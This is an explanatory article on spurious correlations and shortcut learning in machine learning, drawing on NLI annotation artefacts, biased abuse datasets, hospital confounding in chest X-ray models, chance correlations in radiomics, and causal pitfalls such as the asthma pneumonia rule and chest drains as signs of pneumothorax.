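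Word overlap between premise and hypothesis behaves similarly. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Changing "actor" to "teacher" or "paid" to "liked" in the hypothesis breaks the entailment, although changing "The actor" to "An actor" does not. So overlap has a high probability of necessity (PN) for entailment. But overlap is not sufficient for entailment. "The doctor paid the actor" also uses only words from the premise but does not follow from it.

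| Feature and label | PN | PS | Type of feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Titanic", favourable review | Low | Low | Irrelevant |
| "Not", contradiction | High | Low | Context-dependent |
| Word overlap, entailment | High | Low | Context-dependent |
| "The movie is brilliant", favourable review | Depends on the rest of the review | High | Sufficient |

Joshi and colleagues also estimated PN experimentally. They masked the feature in randomly chosen examples, had a language model fill the gap with different words, and labelled the results themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for a punctuation mark. They report using only 20 examples. If that means 20 for each feature, a 95% confidence interval for negation runs from about 0.58 to 0.92, so the experiment can separate negation from punctuation but not from word overlap.

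PN also depends on what replaces the feature. Suppose a premise in SNLI describes a dog and the hypothesis calls it a cat. Replacing "cat" with "bird" preserves the contradiction, but replacing "cat" with "dog" may remove it. The label in this pair depends on whether the animal matches the premise, not on the mention of cats in general.

The choice of replacement matters for current language models too. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measured PN for models' outputs instead of for correct labels. The models rated how risky a prompt was and named the parts that mattered most. Replacing the top-ranked part with a similar passage changed the rating about 31% of the time, compared with 71% for a contrasting passage.

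### Is sufficiency too strict?

Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, and call the feature spurious if this value is above zero. They took the idea from Wang and Jordan, who define a non-spurious feature as a sufficient cause of the label. In Wang and Jordan's example, a dog's face is enough to determine that a picture shows a dog, but grass is not.

Sufficient features are harder to find in language. "The movie is brilliant" usually makes a review favourable, but not if the next sentence is "That is what the studio paid people to say." Joshi and colleagues admit that their definition "may be too strict", because context can arguably change the effect of any feature. Taken literally, the definition would then make every feature spurious, which is Gardner and colleagues' position. As a compromise, Joshi and colleagues suggest treating a feature as non-spurious if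 its PS is high, but they don't say how high.

Their formula is also weaker than their description, which says that a non-spurious feature must be sufficient in any context. PS covers only examples that lack both the feature and the label. In Eisenstein's grammar, every positive sentence without negation resembles "the pizza was delicious", and adding a negation makes it negative. The PS of negation for a negative label is therefore 1. But in the balanced version of the grammar, half the negated sentences are positive. In any task with two labels, a feature that always reverses the label gets the maximum score for both necessity and sufficiency. "Not" has a lower PS in language inference partly because there is a third label, and in long reviews a single "not" may leave the overall opinion unchanged.

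The result also depends on what counts as one feature. In the toy grammar, a sentence containing "wasn't delicious" is always negative, although neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" alone guarantees this in the balanced version. Gardner and colleagues concede that the choice of what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary.

Necessity is therefore the more useful of the two measures for deciding what a model should do. A model should give the same output when "Titanic" changes, but often a different output when "not" changes. Using "not" is a mistake only if the model ignores the words around it. The distinction matters in practice, since Joshi and colleagues found that two tests of reliance on word overlap gave very different results, and that some remedies suited to irrelevant features were harmful when applied to necessary ones.

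### Why data alone cannot settle relevance

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 restaurant reviews in an unfamiliar language, each marked positive or negative. The analyst picks a word and counts the reviews:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| With the word | 400 | 100 |
| Without the word | 100 | 400 |

The word could mean "pizza" or "delicious". Eisenstein's grammar gives these expected counts for the topic when α is 0.6, and for favourable adjectives when both β values are 0.8. Changing the topic never changes a label, but replacing a favourable adjective with an unfavourable one always does. The word's probability of necessity (PN) for a positive label is therefore 0 if it means "pizza" and 1 if it means "delicious". Collecting a million reviews would make the proportions more precise, but it wouldn't show which meaning is right.

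Tian and Pearl show more generally that, without further assumptions, a table of one feature and one label is compatible with any PN from 0 to 1. An experiment on the whole collection narrows the range. Suppose someone who knows the language replaces "pizza" with "sushi" throughout and has annotators label the reviews again, and 500 reviews are now negative. Of these, 400 were already negative reviews of sushi, so at most 100 of the 400 positive pizza reviews can have become negative, and PN is at most 0.25.

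If the word means "delicious", replacing it with an unfavourable adjective throughout reduces the number of positive reviews from 500 to 200. The 100 positive reviews that never contained the word are unaffected, so only 100 of the reviews that did contain it are positive afterwards. At least 300 of the 400 positive reviews that contained the word must therefore have changed label, so PN is at least 0.75.

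| What the analyst knows | PN of "pizza" | PN of "delicious" |
|---|---|---|
| The original counts | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| The original counts and the new totals | 0 to 0.25 | 0.75 to 1 |
| The label of each review before and after the edit | 0 | 1 |

An analyst could also get a single number by assuming that a favourable adjective never makes a review worse. Tian and Pearl call this *monotonicity*. Their formula would then give "delicious" a PN of exactly 0.75. That value is wrong here because the assumption fails for negated sentences, where "wasn't delicious" is worse than "wasn't disappointing".

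The absence of a correlation also does not show whether the label depends on the feature. Each cell of the table would contain 250 reviews if the word named a topic and α were 0, but also if the word were a negation in the balanced grammar. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of statistical independences limits how often a label would stay the same if the feature changed.

### Recording more features and environments

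Recording the other words would help in this example, because the topic adds no information about the sentiment once the analyst knows the verb and the adjective. But this assumes that the recorded words determine the label, and in some datasets the label determines one of the recorded features instead.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, construct such a case with coloured digits. In one version, the digit's shape causes the label, with some noise, and the label then determines the colour in most pictures. In the other version, colour causes the label and the label influences the shape. Each version combines data from two environments in equal parts:

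| Version | Environment | Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape causes the label | 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Shape causes the label | 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Colour causes the label | 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Colour causes the label | 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Either version, pooled | Both | 75% | 85% |

The pooled data are identical in both versions. Shape and colour both agree with the label in 63.75% of pictures, only the shape agrees in 11.25%, only the colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. These figures do not show whether changing the colour would change the label. Lin and colleagues prove that a similar ambiguity exists for a broad class of pooled datasets.

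They also trained models on both versions and tested them on pictures in which the non-causal feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. A method that inferred the environments from the pooled data scored 67% when shape was the cause but 18% when colour was. Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced with their cow-and-camel example, scored 66% and 85% respectively when given the true environment labels, the extra information that the pooled data lacked.

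Environment labels help only if the misleading correlation changes between environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear model in which each spurious feature is a multiple of the label plus noise. If these multiples are the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the features that cause the label. In the paper's simulations, making the environments more different raised the share of correctly identified features from 20% to 100%.

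Comparing datasets may expose an artefact, because the correlation is likely to weaken or disappear in some of them. An incidental correlation is harder to recognise as incidental from the data the more consistently it holds. If cows stood on grass equally often in every country, for example, comparing datasets from different countries would give no sign that grass is irrelevant.

### What has to come from outside the data

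Someone therefore has to supply knowledge of what the label means, how the examples got their labels, and what would count as changing only the feature. For many language tasks this is easy. Eisenstein notes that the sentiment of a film review should not depend on who the actors are, though the two may well be correlated. Readers know this without a full causal model of language. In less obvious cases, annotators can label edited examples, which adds new evidence.

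A language model can now supply some of this knowledge. In MultiNLI, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present, but we can't tell from this figure alone whether the word is relevant. *UNMASK* uses a language model to propose patterns that are "not logically necessary for the classification task". When a pattern passes statistical checks, a model rewrites examples to remove it while preserving the label, and another model checks the meaning. Any errors the models make about the task will affect which features the method reports.

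A writer can usually replace "he never left" with "he stayed" without changing the label, so the label does not depend on the word "never". But it does depend on the word's meaning, and deleting "never" would often reverse the label. Someone has to decide whether the feature is the word or its meaning before anyone can test whether the label depends on it.

Sometimes nobody knows whether a label depends on a feature. Bell and Wang observe that if a correlation must be causal not to be spurious, then judging spuriousness requires determining causation, which is often difficult. A film reviewer can say at once that an actor's name does not determine a review's sentiment. But a radiologist who sees an unfamiliar pattern in a scan may not know whether the disease produces it, and finding out could require new medical research.

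## How do correlations that exist only in a dataset get there?

Explaining why a feature predicts the label in one dataset and not elsewhere usually requires knowing how the dataset was built, whereas judging whether the label depends on the feature requires knowledge of meanings and causes. Artefacts mostly arise in four ways: the people who write or label the examples fall into habits, the builders select examples in a way that ties a topic to a label, the builders pool sources that differ in both appearance and label rate, or a feature matches the labels by chance.

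### Habits of the people who write the examples

Gururangan and colleagues think the workers who wrote the SNLI hypotheses saved time by repeating a few tricks. To write an entailed sentence, a worker could replace a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To write a neutral one, they could add a purpose that the caption did not mention. To write a contradiction, they could say that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity in a caption. Each trick produces a correctly labelled example, but when many workers use the same one, its typical words come to predict the label.

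The instructions may have encouraged this. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the guidelines offered "There are animals outdoors" as an entailed sentence and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a neutral one. "Animal" and "outdoors" were later among the five words most strongly associated with entailment, and purpose clauses, like "to catch a stick", were typical of neutral sentences. The link is plausible but untested, because Gururangan and colleagues did not check whether workers given a different example would use different words.

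Workers' habits also affected the length of the hypotheses. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailed. Workers seem to have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word came from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

Models that could read both sentences did much better where these clues were available. The best of three models scored 93.4% on the SNLI test examples that a classifier had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and 72.7% on the rest. The first group may also be easier for other reasons, so the gap is not an exact measure of reliance on artefacts. Deleting the easy examples can create new artefacts. If a dataset builder removes all contradictions containing "no", the word becomes a sign that a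 sentence is *not* a contradiction.

Gardner and colleagues use a simple model to show why collecting more data does not help. Suppose that a word is equally common with two labels in ordinary language. Whenever a worker thinks of a sentence that pairs the word with the less expected label, they discard it with probability r and think of another. The share of the word's occurrences that have the expected label is then

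1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5 and the worker considers 100 candidate sentences with each label, the worker keeps all 100 with one label and 50 with the other, so the first label's share is 67%. If r is 0.9, the share is 91%. The share does not depend on the number of examples, so collecting ten times as many sentences from the same workers would estimate the 67% more precisely but would not move the share closer to 50%.

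### Selection of what enters the dataset

An artefact can also arise when a dataset is built from existing text. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain between 10 and 300 abusive tweets. Dataset builders who need thousands of abusive examples therefore search for words that often accompany abuse, and these searches also bring their topics into the dataset.

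In 2016, Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published a widely used collection of 16,165 tweets. It contained many posts about whether women should be football commentators. Many of these were sexist, and ordinary tweets about football were largely missing, so "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the four words most strongly associated with abuse.

To see whether this association held more widely, Wiegand and colleagues trained a text classifier on the collection and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier labelled 70% of them abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they judged at most 5% to be abusive.

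Because of how the tweets were selected, two accounts had also written more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and another had written 99% of the racist ones. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising the style or favourite subjects of these three users.

Testing on the collection's own data did not reveal these problems. In cross-validation, where a model is repeatedly trained on most of the data and tested on the rest, the classifier had an F1 score of 80.5 out of 100. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are abusive with the share of abusive posts that the model flags. The score fell to 74.7 when Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 topic words, and to between 53 and 62 when they tested the classifier on five other collections. Differences between the websites and between the teams' definitions of abuse may explain part of the larger drop.

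Medical datasets also involve selection, because they contain only the patients a particular hospital scanned. According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection from one Boston hospital, over-represents critically ill patients. Its disease rates therefore differ substantially from those of general hospital populations.

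### Pooling hospitals with different disease rates

Differences in disease rates become more troublesome when developers combine hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems:

| Hospital system | X-rays | Labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
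| National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University Network for Patient Care | 3,807 | 1.0% |

They measured performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

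A rule that ignores the lungs can do well on the pooled images from NIH and Mount Sinai by giving every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one. At the rates in the table, about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. For a rule with only two scores, the AUC is the average of these two shares, or about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues obtained 0.861.

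An image model can use this rule only if it can recognise the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right, but the network did not need it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

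They then trained pneumonia models on NIH images, Mount Sinai images or both, and tested them on images from other patients. The AUCs were:

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on pooled test images from the two hospitals but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. When tested on NIH and Mount Sinai separately, it was about as good as a model trained on that hospital alone. Its advantage appeared only when the test compared patients from different hospitals, which suggests that it raised its pooled score by recognising which hospital an image came from.

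The pooled model's score of 0.815 in Indiana was the highest of the three, so pooling did not make the model worse there. But a developer who saw only the 0.931 would expect too much of the model. The Indiana estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885, because the data included just 39 cases of pneumonia.

### Changing only the difference in rates

The three hospital systems differed in many ways, so this comparison could not show that the disease rates were responsible. Zech and colleagues therefore built five artificial cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and only its division between the hospitals changed:

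| Rate at NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

With equal rates, the model did about equally well on the pooled test and in Indiana. With 9% at one hospital and 1% at the other (Zech and colleagues call this a tenfold difference), the pooled score rose by 0.07 or 0.12. The Indiana score was lower in every unequal cohort than with equal rates, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the gain did not carry over to Indiana than that unequal rates made the model worse there.

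This case is on the border between an artefact and a correlation that holds in the world. Mount Sinai's patients probably did have pneumonia more often, since most of its X-rays came from portable machines used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. But part of the difference came from labelling, because Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled positive even when a radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

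But the link between an image's appearance and disease held only for those two hospitals. It would help rank patients in a combined queue from both, as long as their patients and equipment stayed the same. It can't be used to tell which of two patients at Mount Sinai has pneumonia, and a third hospital could use similar equipment for much healthier patients. For a model intended for hospitals in general, the correlation is an artefact of which two hospitals supplied the data.

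These correlations can arise even within a single hospital. A network correctly classified all 6,254 test images from Mount Sinai as inpatient or emergency department X-rays. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% for inpatients and 32.8% in the emergency department. Zech and colleagues noticed the visual differences only when they went through the images by hand.

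### When a second hospital makes a model worse

In the Zech study, adding a hospital's data produced misleading test scores. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *When More is Less* that it can also harm some of the patients a model is meant to serve. They used four public chest X-ray collections and nine labels, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. For each pair of collections, they compared a model trained on one with a model trained on both, testing each model on new images from both hospitals.

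They divided the test images into four groups, patients with and without the disease at each hospital, and recorded the model's accuracy in the group where it did worst. Adding training images from the second hospital lowered this *worst-group accuracy* in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included images from that hospital. When they kept the total number of training images fixed, it fell in 51% of comparisons.

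The pattern of errors suggests that the models had learned to recognise the hospital. A model that predicts disease more readily at the hospital with the higher disease rate should become more accurate on sick patients there and on healthy patients at the other hospital. It should become less accurate on healthy patients at the high-rate hospital and on sick patients at the other. Accuracy moved in these directions in 37 of the 47 comparisons where accuracy on the worst group fell.

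Adding a hospital's data tended to do more harm when the disease was rarer there than in the original data. The effect also varied by disease, with worst-group accuracy improving in almost every comparison for an enlarged heart but often falling for pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that pneumonia is harder to see, which makes the hospital a relatively more useful clue. The median worst-group accuracy was only 36% for an enlarged heart and 16% for pneumonia, so many of these comparisons are between models that were already failing one group badly.

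Discarding images to equalise the disease rates helped in 45 of the 47 harmful cases. In 12 of those 45, however, the two-hospital model still did no better than the model trained on one hospital, possibly because discarding images left less training data.

### What newer medical studies find

The 2018 and 2023 results come from an older type of image network, and more recent evidence on pooling is mixed. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, trained models to detect COVID-19 in X-rays from two Spanish hospitals. Half the images from every source showed the disease, so the source could not predict the label. Replacing half of the 300 training images with images from a second hospital that used the same X-ray device made no significant difference. Including images from another manufacturer's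 device lowered the AUC on the first hospital's images by 0.08. Mixing sources can therefore hurt a model even when source and disease are uncorrelated, although the test set had only 94 images.

More data can also help. *Leveraging Large-Scale Public Data for Artificial Intelligence-Driven Chest X-Ray Analysis and Diagnosis* reports that the AUC for pneumonia on external data rose from 0.841 to 0.891 as the training set grew from about 8,000 to 40,000 images.

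Many developers in pathology now start from a *foundation model*, which has already been trained on a large collection of mostly unlabelled tissue images. It converts each image into a list of numbers, and developers train smaller classifiers on those numbers. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten such models. A simple classifier using the numbers from one of them could identify the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 83%.

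They also looked at how this led to mistakes. Their second classifier gave each image the most common label among the images most similar to it, and it sometimes chose the wrong one of two cancer types. If the centre made no difference, the similar images that led to these errors would have come from the patient's own centre 20% of the time. For one model, the closest of these images came from that centre more than 95% of the time.

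Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 models on images of tumour and normal tissue and could still identify the medical centre each image came from with 91% to 100% accuracy. A general model trained on ordinary photographs also reached 91%, which suggests that the differences between centres are easy to see in the images.

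The centre an image came from becomes a shortcut only if it correlates with disease in the dataset, for instance because one hospital supplies mostly malignant samples and another mostly benign ones. To estimate how vulnerable a model would be, Grisi and colleagues tested whether the model placed each image closer to images of the same tissue type from other centres or to images of the other tissue type from its own centre. In 13 of the 20 models, the typical image was closer to its own tissue type. But every model placed some images closer to the other tissue type from their own centre, from 9% of images in the best model to 99% in the worst. Models with fewer such images generally lost less accuracy when the researchers trained classifiers on data containing a shortcut.

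Developers can reduce this sensitivity with extra training that targets differences in tissue stains and scanners. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), this training raised a related robustness score for every model tested, often to around 0.9 out of a maximum of 1, although images of the same tissue type clustered together slightly less well.

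### Chance

A feature can also predict the labels by chance alone. If someone tossed a coin to fill in 1,000 yes-or-no features for 20 patients, each with or without a disease, any given feature would have about a 0.6% chance of matching the diagnosis in at least 16 patients. About six of the 1,000 features would therefore look like tests that are at least 80% accurate.

The same thing happens with continuous measurements. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) simulated 60 observations of many unrelated variables and recorded the strongest correlation between the first variable and any other. This was typically about 0.42 with 800 variables and about 0.48 with 6,400. A combination of four unrelated variables could match the first so closely that, if the first were a gene responsible for a disease, it would be hard to tell from the data whether that gene or the other four were responsible.

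Radiomics studies extract hundreds or thousands of measurements from each medical scan, but often have few patients. Researchers usually keep only the most predictive features and check the result by cross-validation. If they choose the features using all the patients, chance correlations in the test patients have already influenced the choice. *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation* (Demircioğlu, 2021) compared this mistake with the correct procedure, which chooses features from only the training patients in each round of cross-validation. The mistake raised the apparent AUC in all ten datasets, by 0.02 to 0.15. In one dataset with 100 patients and 7,105 features, the mistake produced a perfect AUC of 1, and the correct procedure produced 0.854.

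Choosing features correctly does not remove the problem if researchers try many models and report the best score. Demircioğlu (2026), in *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, tried many combinations of features and models on 32 datasets, then tested the best ones on patients whose data had not been used to select them. The best AUC from cross-validation was too high by an average of 0.06 to 0.13, depending on the version of cross-validation. When the estimate came from a separate set of patients, the average error was close to zero.

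The 2021 comparison found more bias in datasets with more features per patient. In the larger comparison, bias was related to the number of patients but not significantly to the number of features. This is consistent with chance correlations shrinking as data accumulate. With 6,000 patients instead of 60, the strongest correlation among 6,400 unrelated variables would typically fall from 0.48 to about 0.05. New patients from the same hospital are therefore enough to expose a chance correlation, but a correlation that comes from habits, selection or pooling will persist as long as people collect the data in the same way.

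## Why should a correlation that holds in the world still not drive a prediction?

A correlation that disappears in new data is a poor basis for predictions. A model that uses grass as a sign of a cow will usually be right, so the objection to using grass must be different. Critics of such correlations raise several objections. Some concern who suffers from the errors and others concern what people do with a prediction, and each applies to only some correlations.

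### Errors fall on the exceptions

In the invented set of cow and camel photographs, the background indicated the correct animal 95% of the time and the shape did so 90% of the time. A model can combine the two cues by multiplying odds. Multiplying assumes that the cues are independent given the label, so that a cow on sand is as easy to recognise by its shape as a cow on grass.

A picture shows an animal that looks like a cow and stands on sand. Cows and camels are equally common, so the odds of a cow start at 1:1. The cow-like shape multiplies those odds by 9, because shape indicates the right animal nine times for every time it indicates the wrong one. The sand divides them by 19. The odds are then 9:19, a 32% probability of a cow, so the best guess is a camel. A camel-like shape would make a cow even less likely, so the rule with the fewest expected errors labels every cow on sand a camel.

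A more reliable shape cue reverses this:

| Shape cue right | Odds from shape | Odds that a cow-like animal on sand is a cow | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9:1 | 9:19 (32%) | Camel |
| 95% | 19:1 | 19:19 (50%) | Either |
| 99% | 99:1 | 99:19 (84%) | Cow |

The first row is correct, because about two-thirds of the cow-like animals on sand really are camels. The objection to the background rule is that all 50 of its errors fall on animals on unusual ground, compared with only 5 of the shape rule's 100.

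This matters more when the exceptions are people. Suppose a lender predicts whether applicants will repay a loan, using their neighbourhood as the background and their own payment record as the shape. If these were as reliable as the background and shape were, the lender would refuse every creditworthy applicant from the neighbourhood with more defaults, however good their payment record. Other lenders with similar data would refuse the same people, and paying their bills on time would not change the result.

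Average accuracy can hide such groups. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, trained a standard network on MIMIC-IV, a collection of intensive-care records. It was right for 80.0% of patients overall, but for only 72.1% in its worst-performing group. The gap alone does not show that a misleading correlation was responsible, because some combinations of race and gender were also rare in the data.

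The argument depends on a judgement that some errors matter more than others. If all errors are equally bad and affect nobody in particular, as in sorting holiday photographs, the rule with the fewest errors is a sensible choice. But if missing a cow is more than 19/9 (about 2.1) times as bad as mislabelling a camel, it is better to label the cow-like animal on sand a cow, even though the odds that it is one are only 9:19.

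The result also depends on treating every shape as equally informative. Suppose 80% of the photographs are clear and their shapes indicate the right animal 99% of the time, while the rest are so blurred that their shapes do so only 54% of the time. The average is still 90%. A model that accounted for clarity would follow the shape in clear photographs and the background in blurred ones. It would be right on about 98% of all photographs, and on 79% of the animals on unusual ground. A correlation like this does most harm to the exceptions when a model has little good evidence about the individual case, or fails to use it.

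### The prediction may change the treatment behind the correlation

In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained models to estimate a pneumonia patient's probability of dying. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report that one method produced readable rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

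The rule described a true pattern, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care, 25% would die at home, and 11% of other patients die. A model trained on the records would correctly learn the 5% death rate and rank asthma patients as safe. If the hospital then sent them home, 25% would die.

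Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients, because they could see and correct its weight for asthma. They could have corrected the networks for asthma too, but they could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received especially intensive care, for example, a network might have treated pregnancy as a sign of low risk.

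Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It again associated asthma with a lower risk of death, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed this.

Asthma, unlike grass, is relevant because it affects the recorded outcome through treatment. If the same patient had not had asthma, doctors would probably have given less intensive care, and the patient might have died. A correlation can therefore be causal, and hold in every hospital with the same practices, but still be a dangerous basis for deciding whom to treat.

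The records show how patients fared under the care they received, while the hospital needs to know how they would fare under each option. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) expresses the difference with two possible outcomes for each patient, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without it. If higher values of Y are better, the best policy is to treat a patient with features X when

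E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] > t

where E means the expected value and t is the smallest benefit that justifies treatment. A model that predicts only the outcome under past care doesn't estimate this difference.

The same prediction can support opposite decisions. In an example from *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026), a model predicts that a cancer patient will live for two months. If the patients in the training data had little treatment, a stronger treatment might extend this patient's life. If they had the strongest treatment available, palliative care alone may be kinder. Nyberg and colleagues also simulated a perfectly rational doctor who learns from a model's predictions, and found that a single wrong belief at the start could be enough to make patients' outcomes worse than without the model.

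### Harm that improves the accuracy score

Checking a model's accuracy after a hospital starts to use it may not reveal this problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer and decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients who would benefit most.

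Suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour, and that radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumours but does nothing for slow-growing ones:

| Policy | Survivors, fast-growing | Survivors, slow-growing | All survivors | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 40 | 70 | 110 | 0.65 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 20 | 70 | 90 | 0.75 |

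The new policy causes 20 deaths within six months, yet the model's AUC rises. The model ranks patients with slow-growing tumours as more likely to survive, and that ranking has become more accurate because the policy withdrew treatment from the other patients.

Calibration is another measure of accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a simple setting where a hospital treated either everyone or no one before it started using a model. They prove that if the model is well calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it, it was useless for treatment decisions. Its predictions can match the outcomes both times only if the change in treatment didn't affect those outcomes.

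None of this applies when the prediction does not affect the outcome, as when a model labels a photographed cow a camel. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) describes the original pneumonia model as correct for actuarial use but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. A health insurer forecasting deaths under existing care needs the actual death rate of asthma patients, including the effect of intensive care.

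### Chest drains as signs of a collapsed lung

Treatment can also leave visible evidence of a diagnosis. In a *pneumothorax*, air collects between the lung and the chest wall and may collapse the lung. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. A drain in an X-ray is therefore a good indicator of pneumothorax in many hospitals, but the patients who most need a diagnosis don't have a drain.

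Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on the National Institutes of Health chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its errors saw that many of the cases it missed had no drain. The researchers then recorded which pneumothorax images in the test set contained one, and measured the network's performance separately:

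| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of positive predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |

The overall AUC was 0.87. Because 80% of the pneumothorax images contained a drain, this figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that an untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening, while a treated one is usually harmless.

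Size could explain some of the gap, because doctors might insert drains mainly for large pneumothoraces, which are easier to see. But *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports that CheXNet, a network of the same design, performed poorly on pneumothoraces of every size when there was no drain, and performed better as the share of cases with drains rose.

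Models can detect pneumothorax without this clue. In *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) excluded every image with a drain and marked the location of the air in the training images. Their two systems had AUCs of 0.94 and 0.98 on 1,071 images from a later year at the same hospital. These AUCs can't be compared directly with the 0.77 because the patients and labels differed.

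As with asthma, the problem is using the feature for a purpose it doesn't suit. A researcher counting past cases of pneumothorax in an archive could reasonably treat a drain as evidence, but a drain is much less useful for alerting doctors to cases they have missed.

### The user may already have the information

A doctor who receives a model's prediction usually knows other things about the patient. If the prediction depends on those things, it gives the doctor less new information than it seems to.

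Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, using hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, one of the hospital systems in the pneumonia study. They trained models on 17,587 images to predict fractures and 19 other facts. Five of these were the patient's age, sex, body mass index, pain and whether they had recently fallen. The other 14 described the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner, the department and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority. The models predicted all of these facts better than chance, and identified the scanner almost perfectly.

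The fracture model had an AUC of 0.78. To find out how much of this came from the fractures themselves, Badgeley and colleagues created test sets in which the other facts no longer predicted fracture. They kept all 207 test images with fractures and paired them with images without fractures from similar patients. They then made the matching stricter in steps:

| How they chose the images without fractures | AUC |
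|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient traits | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient traits and hospital variables | 0.52 |

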